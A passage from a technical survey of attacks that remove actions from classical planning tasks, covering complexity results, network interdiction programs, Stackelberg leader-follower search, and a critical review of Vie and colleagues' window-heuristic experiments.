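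Questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some easily checked condition holds?" make up the class Σ2P. It contains NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger. Behnke and Steinmetz prove that Stackelberg planning with short plans is Σ2P-complete, using a game about a logical formula. The leader sets some of the formula's variables to true or false. The follower then sets the rest and reaches the goal only by making the formula false. The leader wins if some setting of the leader's variables keeps the formula true for every setting of the follower's.

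An attacker who removes actions can play the same game. For each of the attacker's variables, the task has one action that lets the planner treat the variable as true and another that lets it treat the variable as false. The attacker sets the variable by deleting one of the two. To enforce this, the task gives the planner a shortcut to the goal if both actions of any pair survive, and it includes so many duplicates of every other action that deleting copies is useless. Removal attacks are therefore just as hard as general Stackelberg planning when plans are short.

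Behnke and Steinmetz conclude that, unless NP equals Σ2P, any efficient translation of Stackelberg problems into ordinary planning tasks will sometimes produce tasks whose plans are exponentially longer. This limits the prospects of solving the attacker's problem as a single task with a standard planner.

They also compare the two problems on restricted kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Is there a plan within a given cost? | Can the leader raise the cost to a given level? |
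|---|---|---|
| No restriction | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Plans of polynomial length | NP-complete | Σ2P-complete |
| No negative preconditions, one effect per action | NP-complete | Σ2P-complete |
| No preconditions, two effects per action | NP-complete | Σ2P-complete |
| No preconditions, one effect per action | Polynomial time | NP-complete |

In the last row, planning is trivial because the planner picks the lowest-cost action that adds each missing goal fact. The leader can delete goal facts, and each deletion has its own cost to the leader and its own repair cost to the follower. To do the most damage, the leader has to choose the set of deletions with the highest total repair cost that fits the budget. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. If all actions cost the same, the leader's problem becomes easy too.

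### Leaving no plan at all

An attacker who wants to make the task unsolvable by removing as few actions as possible has a simpler target, the task's smallest disjunctive action landmark. A disjunctive action landmark is a set of actions of which every plan must use at least one, so removing the whole set blocks every plan. Conversely, any set whose removal blocks every plan must contain at least one action from every plan, which makes it a disjunctive action landmark.

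In the air cargo task, the two actions that load cargo 1 at SFO form such a landmark, since every plan has to load cargo 1 into one plane or the other. All 23 pairs that make the task unsolvable are such landmarks. The same is true of every unsolvability attack, but knowing this does not make one easier to find, because checking whether a set is a landmark means checking whether the task is unsolvable without it, which Behnke and Steinmetz show to be PSPACE-complete.

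Vie and colleagues also consider computing a minimum cut of the state graph between the initial state and the goal states, but they reject this because the cut may need more than k removals and the state graph is usually far too large to write down. Even on a small graph with a generous budget, a minimum cut can give the wrong answer, because it minimizes the number of edges removed, while the attacker's budget limits the number of grounded actions removed.

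In the air cargo task, an attacker who relied on a minimum cut of the state graph could remove more actions than necessary. The four edges that leave the initial state form a minimum cut, because there are four routes from the initial state to the goal that share no edge. These edges belong to four different actions, so the attacker would remove all four. Removing just the two actions that load cargo 1 at SFO also makes the goal unreachable. Each of these two actions is possible in 8 states, so removing both deletes 16 edges.

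The right model is a minimum label cut. Each edge of a graph has a label, and deleting a label deletes every edge that has it. The aim is to separate vertex s from vertex t by deleting as few labels as possible. In the state graph, the labels are the grounded actions. According to *The Landscape of Minimum Label Cut (Hedge Connectivity) Problem* (2019), Coudert, Datta and colleagues introduced the problem under the name minimum colour cut.

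A minimum cut can be found in polynomial time, but finding a minimum label cut is NP-hard. *Minimum Label s-t Cut has Large Integrality Gaps* (2019) cites a proof by reduction from the hitting set problem, which is to choose as few elements as possible so that every set in a collection contains at least one of them. Each set can be drawn as a separate path from s to t, with the set's elements as labels on the path's edges. Cutting every path then means choosing an element from every set. An attacker faces the same problem, with plans as the sets and grounded actions as the elements.

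Approximation is hard too. *Approximating the Weighted Minimum Label s-t Cut Problem* (2020) gives a hardness factor of

2^((log n)^(1 − 1/(log log n)^c)), for any constant c < 1/2

where n is the number of nodes. This grows faster than any power of log n. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep the number of deleted labels within that factor of the minimum. The known algorithms guarantee much less, a factor of about n^(2/3) at worst. On a state graph with a million states, that comes to 10,000, which is useless to an attacker with a budget of ten.

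Any label cut problem can be written as a planning task. Each label gets a zero-cost action that unlocks it, and every move along an edge with that label requires the label to be unlocked. If the moves have enough duplicates, the attacker gains nothing by removing them and can only make progress by removing unlocking actions, each of which closes every edge with its label. Planning for such a task is easy, because the planner can unlock every label available to it and then look for a path, but making the task unsolvable with the fewest removals is NP-hard. On a road map, where each removal cuts one segment, the attacker can achieve the same goal by computing a minimum cut.

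### How much protection does hardness give?

The results above imply only that any efficient method for finding the worst removal attack must fail on some inputs, which may look nothing like a real delivery schedule or street map. Cryptography, by contrast, relies on problems that are hard on nearly every randomly chosen input.

The PSPACE result offers even less protection in practice, because people use planners on tasks that planners can solve. If the victim can find a plan in five minutes, an attacker with the same software and a copy of the task can usually test one removal in about the same time. Some removals may slow the search, and proving that no plan remains can take longer than finding one. Still, testing each action of a 50-action plan would take a few hours on one machine, and less on several. Combinations of removals can become too numerous to test, but small budgets limit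 their number.

An attacker needs only a harmful change, not the worst one. On a road map, a minimum cut quickly gives the least-cost attack that lengthens a route at all. In their experiments, Vie and colleagues use a heuristic that recognises patterns learned from small problems, rather than searching for the worst change. In mazes, one wall lengthened or blocked the route in 57% to 67% of cases, depending on what the attacker knew. Against Fast Downward, attacks with up to four removals succeeded on more than 70% of the tasks in six of seven domains. That planner ran in a satisficing configuration, which does not guarantee a least-cost plan, so some of the increases may not reflect a higher least cost.

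Hardness is a greater obstacle for a defender who wants a guarantee than for an attacker. An attacker can stop at the first set of removals that does enough damage. To certify that no k removals can raise the cost of a plan by more than, say, 20%, the defender has to rule out every set of k removals.

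## How can the most damaging change be computed exactly?

A damaging attack must break the current least-cost plan, so each run of an optimal planner rules out every set of k removals that leaves the returned plan intact. All the exact methods below use this fact to avoid testing every set separately, but they differ greatly in how often they run the planner.

### Replanning after each removal

A search that replans after each removal, and branches on which action of the new plan to remove next, will find the worst attack. Suppose the attacker has removed the set S, π is now the least-cost plan, and a larger set R, which contains S and fits the budget, does more damage than S. Then R must include an action of π, because otherwise π would still work if R were removed and the cost could not have risen. At least one branch from S therefore leads towards R. After at most k steps, the search reaches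 R or a smaller set that does just as much damage.

In the air cargo task, this branching search succeeds even if it starts from the plan that uses only plane 1, although testing only pairs of actions from that plan fails. Suppose the search first deletes "load cargo 1 into plane 1 at SFO". The planner then returns the plan that uses only plane 2, and the search tries deleting each of that plan's six actions separately. Deleting the loading or unloading of cargo 2 raises the cost to 8, and deleting any of the other four actions leaves no plan.

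Over all six first deletions, the search tests 36 pairs and finds all 27 that do damage. It takes 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 planner runs, while testing every pair takes 190. An attacker who wants only the worst pair can stop at the first one that makes the task unsolvable, because an unsolvable task has infinite cost, which no other attack can exceed.

### Road networks as integer programs

For road networks, operations researchers write the whole attack as one optimisation problem and give it to a general-purpose solver. Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest-Path Network Interdiction*, let the attacker either destroy an arc or make it longer. Let c_ij be the length of the arc from i to j, d_ij the length that an attack adds to it, and r_ij the cost of attacking it. The variable x_ij is 1 if the attacker chooses that arc and 0 otherwise. With a budget of B, the problem is

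max over x of [ min over routes P from s to t of Σ (c_ij + d_ij x_ij) ], subject to Σ r_ij x_ij ≤ B

where the first sum runs over the arcs of P and the second over all arcs. Standard solvers cannot take this directly, because it has a minimisation inside a maximisation. Linear programming duality turns the inner problem into a maximisation too. Give every junction i a number u_i, starting with u_s = 0, and do not let the number rise along any arc by more than that arc's length. Adding up the rises along any route shows that u_t cannot exceed the length of that route, so it cannot exceed the shortest. If every u_i is the true distance from s, u_t reaches this limit. The largest possible u_t is therefore the length of the shortest path, and the attacker's problem becomes a mixed-integer program:

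maximise u_t
subject to u_j − u_i ≤ c_ij + d_ij x_ij for every arc (i, j),
Σ r_ij x_ij ≤ B, u_s = 0, and every x_ij either 0 or 1

Torralba, Speicher and colleagues illustrate this with a small road map in a conference talk on *Faster Stackelberg Planning via Symbolic Search and Information Sharing*. A vehicle must travel from junction I to junction G. Its shortest route goes through A, along roads of length 2 and 3, so the numbers are u_I = 0, u_A = 2 and u_G = 5. Blocking the road from A to G relaxes the constraint u_G − u_A ≤ 3. u_G can then rise to 16, where the next-shortest route limits it.

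To model a destroyed arc, one can set d_ij to a constant M larger than the length of any route. An answer of M or more then means that the attack has cut off t. However, a large M slows the solver, which computes bounds by temporarily allowing fractional attacks. Attacking a tenth of an arc already appears to do enormous damage, so the bounds are loose and the solver has to examine many more cases.

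The same program can describe a planning task. Each state gets a number, and all edges of the same grounded action share one x. The air cargo task needs 64 numbers for its states, 20 yes-or-no variables, and 256 inequalities for the edges, plus a few more for the four goal states. A solver can easily handle that, but a Rubik's cube has far too many states for such a program.

On series-parallel networks, dynamic programming can replace the integer program. Busam, Schäfer and Ruzika (2020), in *The two player shortest path network interdiction problem*, give a method for an attacker who wants to delay two travellers at once. For a single traveller, it reduces to two rules. Let f(b) be the longest shortest path that an attacker can force through a part of the network by spending b there. For two parts joined end to end, with functions f₁ and f₂,

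f(b) = max over a from 0 to b of [ f₁(a) + f₂(b − a) ]

and for two parts side by side, the sum inside the brackets becomes the smaller of the two values, because the traveller takes the shorter side. If each arc has its own removal cost, the problem is NP-complete even on these networks, and the method is fast only when the budget is a fairly small number.

### Adding one route at a time

Israeli and Wood also develop decomposition algorithms, which they report are more efficient than solving the program directly. The basic method, Benders decomposition, keeps a list of routes and adds to it only when necessary. A master problem finds the attack within the budget that would do the most damage if the traveller could use only the listed routes. A path-finder then computes the traveller's shortest route under that attack and adds it to the list. The master problem gives an upper bound on the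 damage, because the traveller may have better routes that are not yet listed. The path-finder gives the damage that the attacker can actually achieve. When the two values are equal, the attack is optimal.

Extra constraints called supervalid inequalities strengthen the master problem. They may rule out feasible attacks, but they must keep the optimal ones unless the best attack found so far is already optimal. For example, if the best attack so far forces a route of length 16, a better one must hit at least one arc of every listed route whose original length is 16 or less.

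Pan and Schild say this approach efficiently solves graphs of up to a few thousand vertices. The figure is second-hand and given without a budget, so it is at best a rough guide to what the method can handle.

The loop also works for planning tasks if an optimal planner replaces the path-finder. The master then needs no state graph. It only has to find k or fewer actions that include at least one from every plan on the list. For the air cargo task with k = 2, the listed plans might be:

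1. the plan that uses only plane 1, at a cost of 6;
2. the plan that uses only plane 2, also at 6;
3. a plan in which each plane carries the cargo that starts beside it, again at 6;
4. the eight-step plan in which both planes first fly across empty.

Any pair that hits all four makes the task unsolvable, so the loop needs at most five planner runs, compared with 43 for the branching search. But the master has to solve a hitting set problem in each iteration. That problem is also NP-hard, though in practice it is often far easier than another round of optimal planning.

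Vorobeychik and Pritchard (2018) describe the same loop with the defender moving first. In their plan interdiction problem, the planner is an intruder in a computer network, and the interdictor is the administrator, who patches software or changes the network. Each measure can alter the initial state, remove some of the intruder's actions, or both. The administrator minimises the sum of the expected losses and the cost of the measures, so the best choice may leave a low-value target exposed because protecting it would cost more than losing it.

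Letchford and Vorobeychik are credited with a solution for the case without chance events, which adds the intruder's plans to an integer program one by one. The planner it uses, SGPlan, finds only approximately optimal plans, so it may miss an intrusion that an optimal planner would have added. Uncertainty about the intruder's starting position and abilities makes the problem much harder, and the earlier methods could not handle even small instances of that version.

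### Stackelberg planning

Because a saboteur may have to travel to a road before cutting it, Speicher and colleagues let the attacker plan as well. A Stackelberg planning task has one set of facts and one initial state, but separate actions for the leader (the attacker) and the follower. Only the follower has a goal to reach. The leader tries to make the follower's plan expensive while keeping its own cost low.

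For each state s that the leader (the attacker) can bring about, let L*(s) be the leader's lowest cost of reaching s and F*(s) the follower's lowest plan cost from s. A state s dominates a state t if L*(s) ≤ L*(t) and F*(s) ≥ F*(t), with at least one inequality strict. The solution is the Pareto frontier, the set of states that no other state dominates. The frontier covers every budget, so the leader's budget doesn't have to be fixed. A leader with a budget of k chooses the frontier state with the highest F*(s) among those with L*(s) ≤ k.

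On the road map with junctions I, A and G, the saboteur starts on foot at A. Walking along a road costs 1, and so does blocking one. Torralba and colleagues list four of the saboteur's options.

| Saboteur's plan | Saboteur's cost | Driver's least cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 5 |
| Block A–G | 1 | 16 |
| Walk to C, walk to D, block D–E | 3 | 5 |
| Walk to G, block G–A, block G–F | 3 | Infinite |

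Blocking D–E is a waste of effort, since doing nothing dominates it. The other three options form the frontier.

A removal attack becomes a Stackelberg task if every grounded action requires its own "enabled" fact and the leader can delete each of these facts with one action of cost 1. In the air cargo task, the leader has 20 such actions. The frontier has only two entries, (0, 6) and (2, ∞). The four pairs of deletions that raise the plan's cost to 8 do not appear, because another pair makes the task unsolvable.

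### Searching through the leader's options

The basic algorithm, leader-follower search, explores all the states that the leader can reach. It repeats these steps until its queue is empty:

1. Take the next leader state from the queue.
2. Run an optimal planner from that state to find the follower's least cost.
3. Add the state to the provisional frontier unless a state already there dominates it, and delete any states that it dominates.
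4. Apply each available leader action and put the resulting states in the queue, except those that the search has already reached at the same cost or less.

With 20 possible removals, the air cargo leader can reach 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, and each one would need a planner run. Speicher and colleagues reduce this work with three pruning methods that leave the frontier unchanged.

Follower-search pruning avoids planner runs. If the follower's current plan still works after a leader action, its cost is an upper bound on the follower's new least cost. If the state would not reach the frontier even at this upper bound, the search skips the planner. In the air cargo task, 14 of the 20 single removals leave the plane 1 plan intact, so only 6 need a planner run. The method is especially useful when the leader has to travel, because movement alone never breaks the follower's plan.

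Leader-search pruning uses an upper bound on the follower's least cost to discard whole branches. Before the search starts, the algorithm computes this bound by removing from the initial state every fact that the leader might be able to delete and finding the follower's least cost there. No leader plan can raise that cost further. Once the search finds a state that reaches the bound, it can discard every state that costs the leader more. When the leader can delete every "enabled" fact, deleting them all makes the task unsolvable. Once the search finds two removals that are enough to do this, it can ignore all larger sets, which leaves at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 states.

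Strong stubborn sets, a technique from program verification, reduce the number of leader actions the search must try in each state. The leader must eventually break the follower's current plan to make any progress, so the set starts with all leader actions that delete a fact the plan needs. The search then adds any actions that may be needed to enable those, and any that interfere with them. It can postpone all other actions without losing a frontier entry. In a pure removal attack, the removals do not depend on each other, so the set contains only removals of actions in the current plan. Leader-follower search then branches in the same way as replanning after each removal.

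### Experiments with roads, walls and networks

Speicher and colleagues built 3,263 Stackelberg tasks from five benchmark domains, with between 1 and 4,096 leader actions, and limited each task to 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. In three transport domains, Logistics, Nomystery and Visitall, each damaging leader action removes one road connection. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the leader puts a wall in a cell. In Pentest, the follower is an intruder and the leader is an administrator who closes ports or patches software. The cost of an exploit is −log p, where p is its probability of success, so the least-cost plan is the one most likely to succeed.

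Removing a road disables every drive along it, so these attacks are coarser than removing single grounded actions. A pure removal attack on a task with thousands of grounded actions would need as many leader actions as the largest of these tests had.

The share of tasks that the search completed depended heavily on the domain. In Sokoban, it was between 80% and 100%, regardless of the number of leader actions. These rates were high because a few walls usually made the puzzle unsolvable, so the search could stop early. In Nomystery and Pentest, the share fell steeply as the number of leader actions grew. In Logistics and Visitall, it was extremely low even with very few leader actions, because computing the follower's optimal plans took too long.

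Pruning often cut the running time by several orders of magnitude but made little difference to the number of tasks solved. The main exception was Pentest, where the search without pruning solved considerably fewer tasks when there were four or more leader actions.

Speicher and colleagues also tried a greedy variant that differs only in using a satisficing planner for the follower. In Logistics and Visitall, the best version of this search solved about 90% of the tasks with the fewest leader actions, and the share solved fell linearly as the number of leader actions grew. It gained about 10 percentage points in Nomystery and even less in Pentest.

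The search that finds these extra solutions also exaggerates the damage. If the planner returns an unnecessarily expensive plan after an attack, the search attributes the whole cost to the attack. To measure the error, Speicher and colleagues compared the area under the greedy frontier with the area under the optimal one. On average, the greedy area was about 10% larger, but in Visitall it was twice as large. The planner often returned very roundabout routes there, which cost more than the supposed upper limit on the damage the leader could do. The search then stopped early, as if it had already found the worst attack, and missed much of the frontier.

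### Sharing work between planner runs

Leader-follower search solves many follower tasks that differ only in which actions the leader has taken. The 2018 version checks whether a plan still works after one more leader action, but does not reuse it elsewhere in the search. Symbolic leader search, a method by Torralba and colleagues, reuses every plan throughout the search.

The search goes through the leader's options in order of cost, starting with doing nothing. It stores sets of leader states as binary decision diagrams, which compactly represent a set as a true-or-false function. The time to combine two sets depends on the size of their diagrams, not the number of states, so the search can often handle huge sets without listing their members.

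Whenever the planner finds a plan, the method works backwards from the goal to find what the plan needs. On the road map, the saboteur can be at any of nine junctions, and each of three roads can be open or blocked, which makes 72 combinations. The first planner run returns the driver's plan through A, which needs only the road A–G to be open, so it gives the answer for all 36 combinations in which A–G is open. The next run, with A–G blocked, returns the detour of length 16, which needs the road F–G, and this covers another 18. A third run covers the last 18, in which both roads are blocked and no route exists.

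In a removal attack, the candidates left after each run are the sets that hit every plan found so far. The master problem in the decomposition method is to find these same sets.

Most of the remaining planner runs don't need to find an optimal plan either. Suppose the search has already found an attack that forces the follower to a cost of 16. It can then dismiss any new candidate that costs the leader at least as much if it finds a follower plan of cost 16 or less. Torralba and colleagues first give a fast greedy planner one second to find such a plan, and call an optimal planner only if the greedy one fails. They also reuse lower and upper bounds on the remaining cost from one follower task to the next. For example, if the leader only removes follower actions, a lower bound for the original task stays valid after every attack.

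They compared this with the older leader search on the 2018 style of benchmark and on a new set, because the older tasks were poor tests. In the older tasks that the planners solved, frontiers averaged between 1.3 and 2.3 entries. Often the leader's only sensible choices were to do nothing or to make the task unsolvable with a few actions. The new tasks have more locations for each object, which gives the follower more detours and the leader more ways to force them. Frontiers in the Transport domain averaged 4.2 entries and had up to 17.

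The table gives the number of tasks solved with the best version of symbolic leader search in each case. The follower's optimal planner was either A* or a symbolic search that works from both ends.

| Benchmark set | Tasks | Older search, A* | New search, A* | Older search, symbolic planner | New search, symbolic planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 style | 1,987 | 681 | 653 | 586 | 653 |
| More locations | 1,018 | 631 | 698 | 601 | 786 |
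| More locations, optional goals | 1,018 | 490 | 593 | 507 | 695 |

The one loss, from 681 to 653, comes from the Pentesting domain, where the huge number of variables makes the decision diagrams unwieldy. The new search often ran more than ten times as fast when the frontier had three or more entries. With only one or two, both methods needed few planner runs, so there was little time to save. Even in the new search, nearly all the time went into solving follower tasks with the optimal planner.

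The optional goals in the last row distinguish a follower that misses one delivery from one that misses them all. The usual definition treats the task as unsolvable in both cases. Torralba and colleagues give each goal a value and let the follower skip goals, so it maximises the total value of the goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions. In their tests, every goal is worth 10,000, far more than any plan costs. The planner doesn't need to change, because skipping a goal can be modelled as an extra action whose cost equals the goal's value.

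Making the goals optional distinguishes between the 23 pairs of deletions that would otherwise make the air cargo task unsolvable. Deleting the two actions that load cargo 1 at SFO leaves that cargo undelivered, but the other still reaches its destination in three steps, for a total cost of 10,003. Only one pair leaves both cargoes undelivered and raises the total to 20,000, so it is the single worst pair on the frontier. It consists of the two flights on which the planes would leave their starting airports.

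### When grounding is the obstacle

All of this assumes that the planner can list all the grounded actions. *Lifted Stackelberg Planning*, by Sauer, Steinmetz and colleagues (2023), addresses tasks where it cannot. Models of web infrastructure can easily contain tens of thousands of objects, and an action template with several parameters then has too many groundings to list. A lifted planner works with the templates and grounds only the actions it needs.

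The leader-follower search can stay almost the same, but the pruning methods have to change. Stubborn sets are the hardest to adapt because they are sets of grounded leader actions. If the follower's plan needs a particular fact, Sauer and colleagues add each leader template that can delete that fact to the set, and fix only the parameters required to delete it.

They compared their planner with the grounded search from 2018, using all pruning methods in both. The total numbers of tasks solved in each group of domains were as follows.

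| Benchmark group | Tasks | Optimal, grounded | Optimal, lifted | Greedy, grounded | Greedy, lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly easy to ground | 2,349 | 1,432 | 151 | 1,964 | 1,974 |
| Hard to ground | 1,460 | 261 | 280 | 321 | 774 |
| Web infrastructure | 1,240 | 180 | 408 | 249 | 1,108 |

The grounded planner could ground only 295 of the 1,240 web tasks, so it could not solve the rest. On tasks that are easy to ground, the lifted planner did very badly at optimal planning and often could not find the follower's plan even before any attack. This was partly because no lifted version of the strong heuristic LM-cut was available, so it had to use a much weaker one. Most of the lifted planner's advantage on other tasks comes from greedy follower planning, which cannot guarantee a correct frontier.

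Stubborn sets raised the number of web tasks solved by the greedy lifted search from 1,054 to 1,108, but reduced the number of hard-to-ground Logistics tasks it solved from 288 to 161. Constructing the sets still involves grounding some leader actions, and the instances of these Logistics tasks that the grounded planner could process had about 210,000 leader actions on average.

Behnke and Steinmetz (2024) count all these planners as versions of leader-follower search, then the only general approach to Stackelberg planning. The improvements have not all been combined. Sauer and colleagues built on the 2018 algorithm and leave it to future work to add Torralba and colleagues' information sharing to lifted search.

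## How well do heuristic attacks work on problems too large to solve exactly?

Exact methods run an optimal planner repeatedly, so they fail when a single run takes too long. Even when each run is quick, they can run out of time because the number of possible removal sets grows so fast. Pozanco and colleagues searched through sets of removals in 300 planning environments, with eight aims and 15 minutes for each. They found an improvement in about 16% of cases when the aim was to reveal or conceal the agent's goal or plan, and in 27.5% when it was to keep the agent near or away from certain places. Some environments may have had no improvement to find, but the search had particular trouble in domains with many actions.

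On a large task, an attacker needs a way to choose removals without testing each one. The window heuristic of Vie and colleagues collects successful attacks on small tasks and repeats them wherever part of a large task looks the same. It resembles a pattern database, a table of solved fragments that Culberson and Schaeffer introduced in 1998 to speed up search, except that it stores ways to obstruct a plan.

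### Building a table of windows

The attacker needs the domain's action templates and a supply of small random tasks. For each small task, the attacker takes these steps:

1. Compute a plan.
2. Delete each action of that plan in turn, replan, and note which deletion raises the cost most.
3. Cut out a window, a short run of states and actions around the worst deletion.
4. Strip from the window every fact that stays true throughout.
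5. Add the window to the table or, if an equivalent one is already there, add one to its count.

At the end, the attacker discards the windows with low counts. If 200 small tasks have plans of 20 actions each, the procedure takes 200 × 21 = 4,200 planner runs, which the attacker needs to do only once per domain.

For STRIPS tasks, Vie and colleagues use windows of four states joined by three actions, and the action to delete is the last of the three. (In mazes, a window is a three-by-three patch of the map.) Take a small air cargo task with a single plane. Plane 1 and cargo 1 are at SFO, cargo 2 is at JFK, and the goal is to bring cargo 1 to JFK. The plan is to load, fly and unload. Deleting the unloading leaves no plan, because nothing else can put cargo 1 on the ground at JFK. The stored window then looks like this:

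| Moment | Facts in the window |
|---|---|
| At the start | Cargo 1 at SFO, plane 1 at SFO |
| After loading | Cargo 1 in plane 1, plane 1 at SFO |
| After flying | Cargo 1 in plane 1, plane 1 at JFK |
| After unloading (the action to delete) | Cargo 1 at JFK, plane 1 at JFK |

"Cargo 2 at JFK" is missing because it is true in all four states. If the states are S₁ to S₄, the attacker computes their common part

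Δ = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃ ∩ S₄

and stores each state as Sᵢ \ Δ. Without this step, the same attack would need a separate entry for every possible arrangement of idle planes and cargoes.

Object names don't matter either. Two windows are equivalent if they use the same action templates and a one-to-one renaming of objects turns one into the other. A window in which plane 2 carries cargo 5 from Philadelphia to Phoenix therefore counts as another occurrence of the window above.

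The counts matter because one window may do damage in half of all small tasks and another in only one in a thousand. Keeping only the frequent ones makes it more likely that a match on a large task will do damage. Window length involves a similar trade-off, because a longer window describes the situation more precisely, which makes a match more likely to be harmful but also rarer. Vie and colleagues chose a length of four states by trial.

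The attacker tries only one deletion at a time on each small task, so the table cannot include pairs of deletions that are harmless separately but damaging together.

### Attacking a large task

On a large task, the attacker runs a simple forward search from the initial state. Before expanding a state, the attacker takes the states and actions around it, strips the constant facts and looks for an equivalent window in the table. If the first three states of a stored window match, the attacker deletes the action that would complete it. For the window above, the search has just loaded a cargo and flown it somewhere, so the attacker deletes the action that would unload it there. The search then continues without that action until the attacker has made k deletions or the search reaches the goal.

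This procedure never runs a planner to test a deletion. The search doesn't have to succeed, because the attacker can stop after k matches, so in principle the method works on tasks that the attacker cannot solve. The attacker instead assumes that the victim's planner will explore the same part of the state graph, and that an action essential in a small task is also important in the large one.

The second assumption can fail even in the air cargo task with two planes and two cargoes. The window matches four deliveries there, because either plane can carry either cargo. No single deletion raises the least cost of that task, so deleting the first unloading action the search finds has no effect. With a budget of two, the attacker would delete one of six pairs of unloading actions. Two of those pairs make the task unsolvable, one raises the least cost from 6 to 8, and three have no effect. If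 each pair is equally likely, the success rate is one half, compared with 27 in 190 for pairs of arbitrary actions. The window helps the attacker find the right kind of action but doesn't identify which two to delete together.

### Seven domains

Vie and colleagues tested the heuristic on tasks from seven domains, with an offline black-box attacker and Fast Downward as the victim's planner. They first used Fast Downward to solve the original task. The attacker then chose up to ten grounded actions, which the researchers deleted while Fast Downward was grounding the task. Fast Downward solved the reduced task with the same settings, and the researchers compared the two plan costs.

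Those settings used a best-first search with two heuristics and first tried the actions the heuristics marked as helpful. This was one of the best configurations in Helmert's 2006 tests, but it is satisficing. The attacker's planner was much simpler. In one domain it used breadth-first search, which explores states in order of their distance from the start. In the others it used A* with either an additive heuristic, which estimates the cost of each goal fact separately and adds up the estimates, or a crude count of missing goal facts.

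Barman is about a robot bartender, Hiking is about organising a walking trip, and Tetris is about clearing blocks from part of a board. In Floortile, robots paint floor tiles. Airport deals with ground traffic at Munich Airport, Openstacks with the order in which a factory makes its products, and data-network with processing data across servers. The last column of the table gives the smallest number of tasks consistent with both the success rate and the average costs reported for each domain.

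| Domain | Small tasks used | Windows kept | Attacker's search | Success with up to 4 removals | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 200 | 5 | A*, additive | 85.71% | 12 of 14 |
| Floortile | 200 | 35 | A*, additive | 95.00% | 19 of 20 |
| Hiking | 100 | 11 | Breadth-first | 75.00% | 15 of 20 |
| Tetris | 200 | 24 | A*, missing goals | 70.59% | 12 of 17 |
| Airport | 15 | 8 | A*, additive | 100.00% | Not stated |
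| Openstacks | 10 | 34 | A*, additive | 100.00% | Not stated |
| Data-network | 15 | 19 | A*, missing goals | 41.67% | 5 of 12 |

One removal left every Openstacks task without a plan, and two removals did the same to every Airport task. In the other domains, the average increase in plan cost varied with the budget as follows.

| Domain | 1 removal | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
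| Barman | 0.21 | 3.64 | 8.57 | 2.71 | 11.71 | 14.5 |
| Floortile | 2.6 | 3.95 | 5.05 | 4.05 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| Hiking | 2.2 | 1.55 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Tetris | 9.18 | 10.47 | 16.47 | 15.00 | 16.53 | 23.29 |
| Data-network | 56.75 | 87.67 | 73.83 | −7.00 | 146.08 | 120.16 |

These increases are absolute, and Vie and colleagues do not give the original plan costs. An increase of 8.57 could therefore be a large or small share of a Barman plan's cost, and comparing increases across domains makes little sense.

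Vie and colleagues attribute the differences in success to whether a task's goal divides into independent sub-goals. If two packages need delivering, an attack that disrupts one delivery leaves the plan for the other intact, so the planner only has to replan the disrupted one. They say data-network tasks divide in this way, while Floortile and Hiking tasks do not.

Independence between sub-goals can explain a smaller cost increase, but not why an attack would fail. A plan has to achieve every sub-goal, so blocking one delivery makes the whole task unsolvable, even if the deliveries are independent. A task is better protected if it offers several ways to achieve each sub-goal. With 20 planes at SFO, an attacker would have to delete 20 loading actions to keep cargo 1 from leaving. The two properties may often occur together, but Vie and colleagues measured neither independence nor the number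 of alternatives.

### How much of this is the attack?

The success rates are based on few tasks. If we treat the 17 Tetris tasks as a random sample of all such tasks, 12 successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 87% for the true success rate. For data-network, 5 successes in 12 tasks give an interval of about 19% to 68%.

It is unclear whether the attack succeeded on 5 data-network tasks. The results table gives a success rate of 41.67% with four removals, but the text gives 58.32% for the same experiment and says that the rate stays around 50% to 60%. These figures correspond to 5 and 7 tasks out of 12, so one of them is probably the share of tasks on which the attack failed.

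A more basic difficulty is that the victim was a satisficing planner. Vie and colleagues note that in data-network tasks it often faces many states that look equally good, and usually chooses among them at random. It might therefore return plans of different cost on two runs of the same unmodified task. They report no repeated runs, so the size of this variation is unknown.

The data-network averages suggest that it is large. The average cost rose by 72.83 with five removals, fell by 7 with six, rose by 4.67 with seven and rose by 146.08 with eight. The fall cannot reflect a lower least cost.

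The same variation can inflate the success rate. If the removals only pushed the planner onto a different plan, equally likely to be better or worse, about half the tasks would end up with a more expensive plan and count as successes. Both of the conflicting figures for data-network are close to one half. The average increase was positive for nine of the ten budgets, but these results aren't independent, because all ten comparisons use the same original plans. If those plans happened to be good, almost any change would have appeared to raise the cost.

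Adding the kind of clutter that Vallati and Chrpa used would measure the variation, because any change in plan cost would then come from the planner. They found no significant change, which suggests that planner variation is small in some domains. But they used other domains and mostly other planners, so their result may not hold for data-network.

For five of the domains, Vie and colleagues took their tasks from a competition track for optimal planners, so an optimal planner could probably have solved at least some of them before and after each attack and given the true change in least cost. This choice also means that the experiments provide little evidence about tasks too large to solve exactly, which are the ones the heuristic is for.

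Vie and colleagues say that they leave unsolvable tasks out of the averages, but the reported averages may include them. In Hiking, the average increase is 1.05 for every budget from three to ten. If plan costs are whole numbers, an average of 1.05 must cover at least 19 of the 20 tasks. Either almost none of the 15 tasks on which the attack succeeded became unsolvable, or the average counts the unsolvable tasks as increases of zero. The averages in the other domains are also consistent with including every task at every budget.

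If unsolvable tasks do count as zero, the average falls each time the attack turns an expensive task into an impossible one, which would explain the shrinking Floortile average. Separate counts of unsolvable and merely more expensive tasks would have settled the question. Apart from Airport and Openstacks, the paper gives only a general statement that in some domains 70% of tasks became unsolvable with three removals, out of more than 500 available actions. (The abstract attributes this result to Fast Forward, an older planner, although the tests used Fast Downward.)

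The Hiking average may also stay constant because of a limit in the heuristic. The attacker's search ends when it reaches the goal, even if some of the budget is left. If it finds only three matching windows on the way, raising the budget from three to ten has no effect.

Some of the tables of windows are also hard to reconcile with the published procedure, which adds at most one window for each small task. The attacker's table has 34 windows from 10 tasks for Openstacks and 19 from 15 for data-network. Presumably Vie and colleagues stored several windows per task in these domains, but they don't mention this in their description.

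### The missing comparison with random removals

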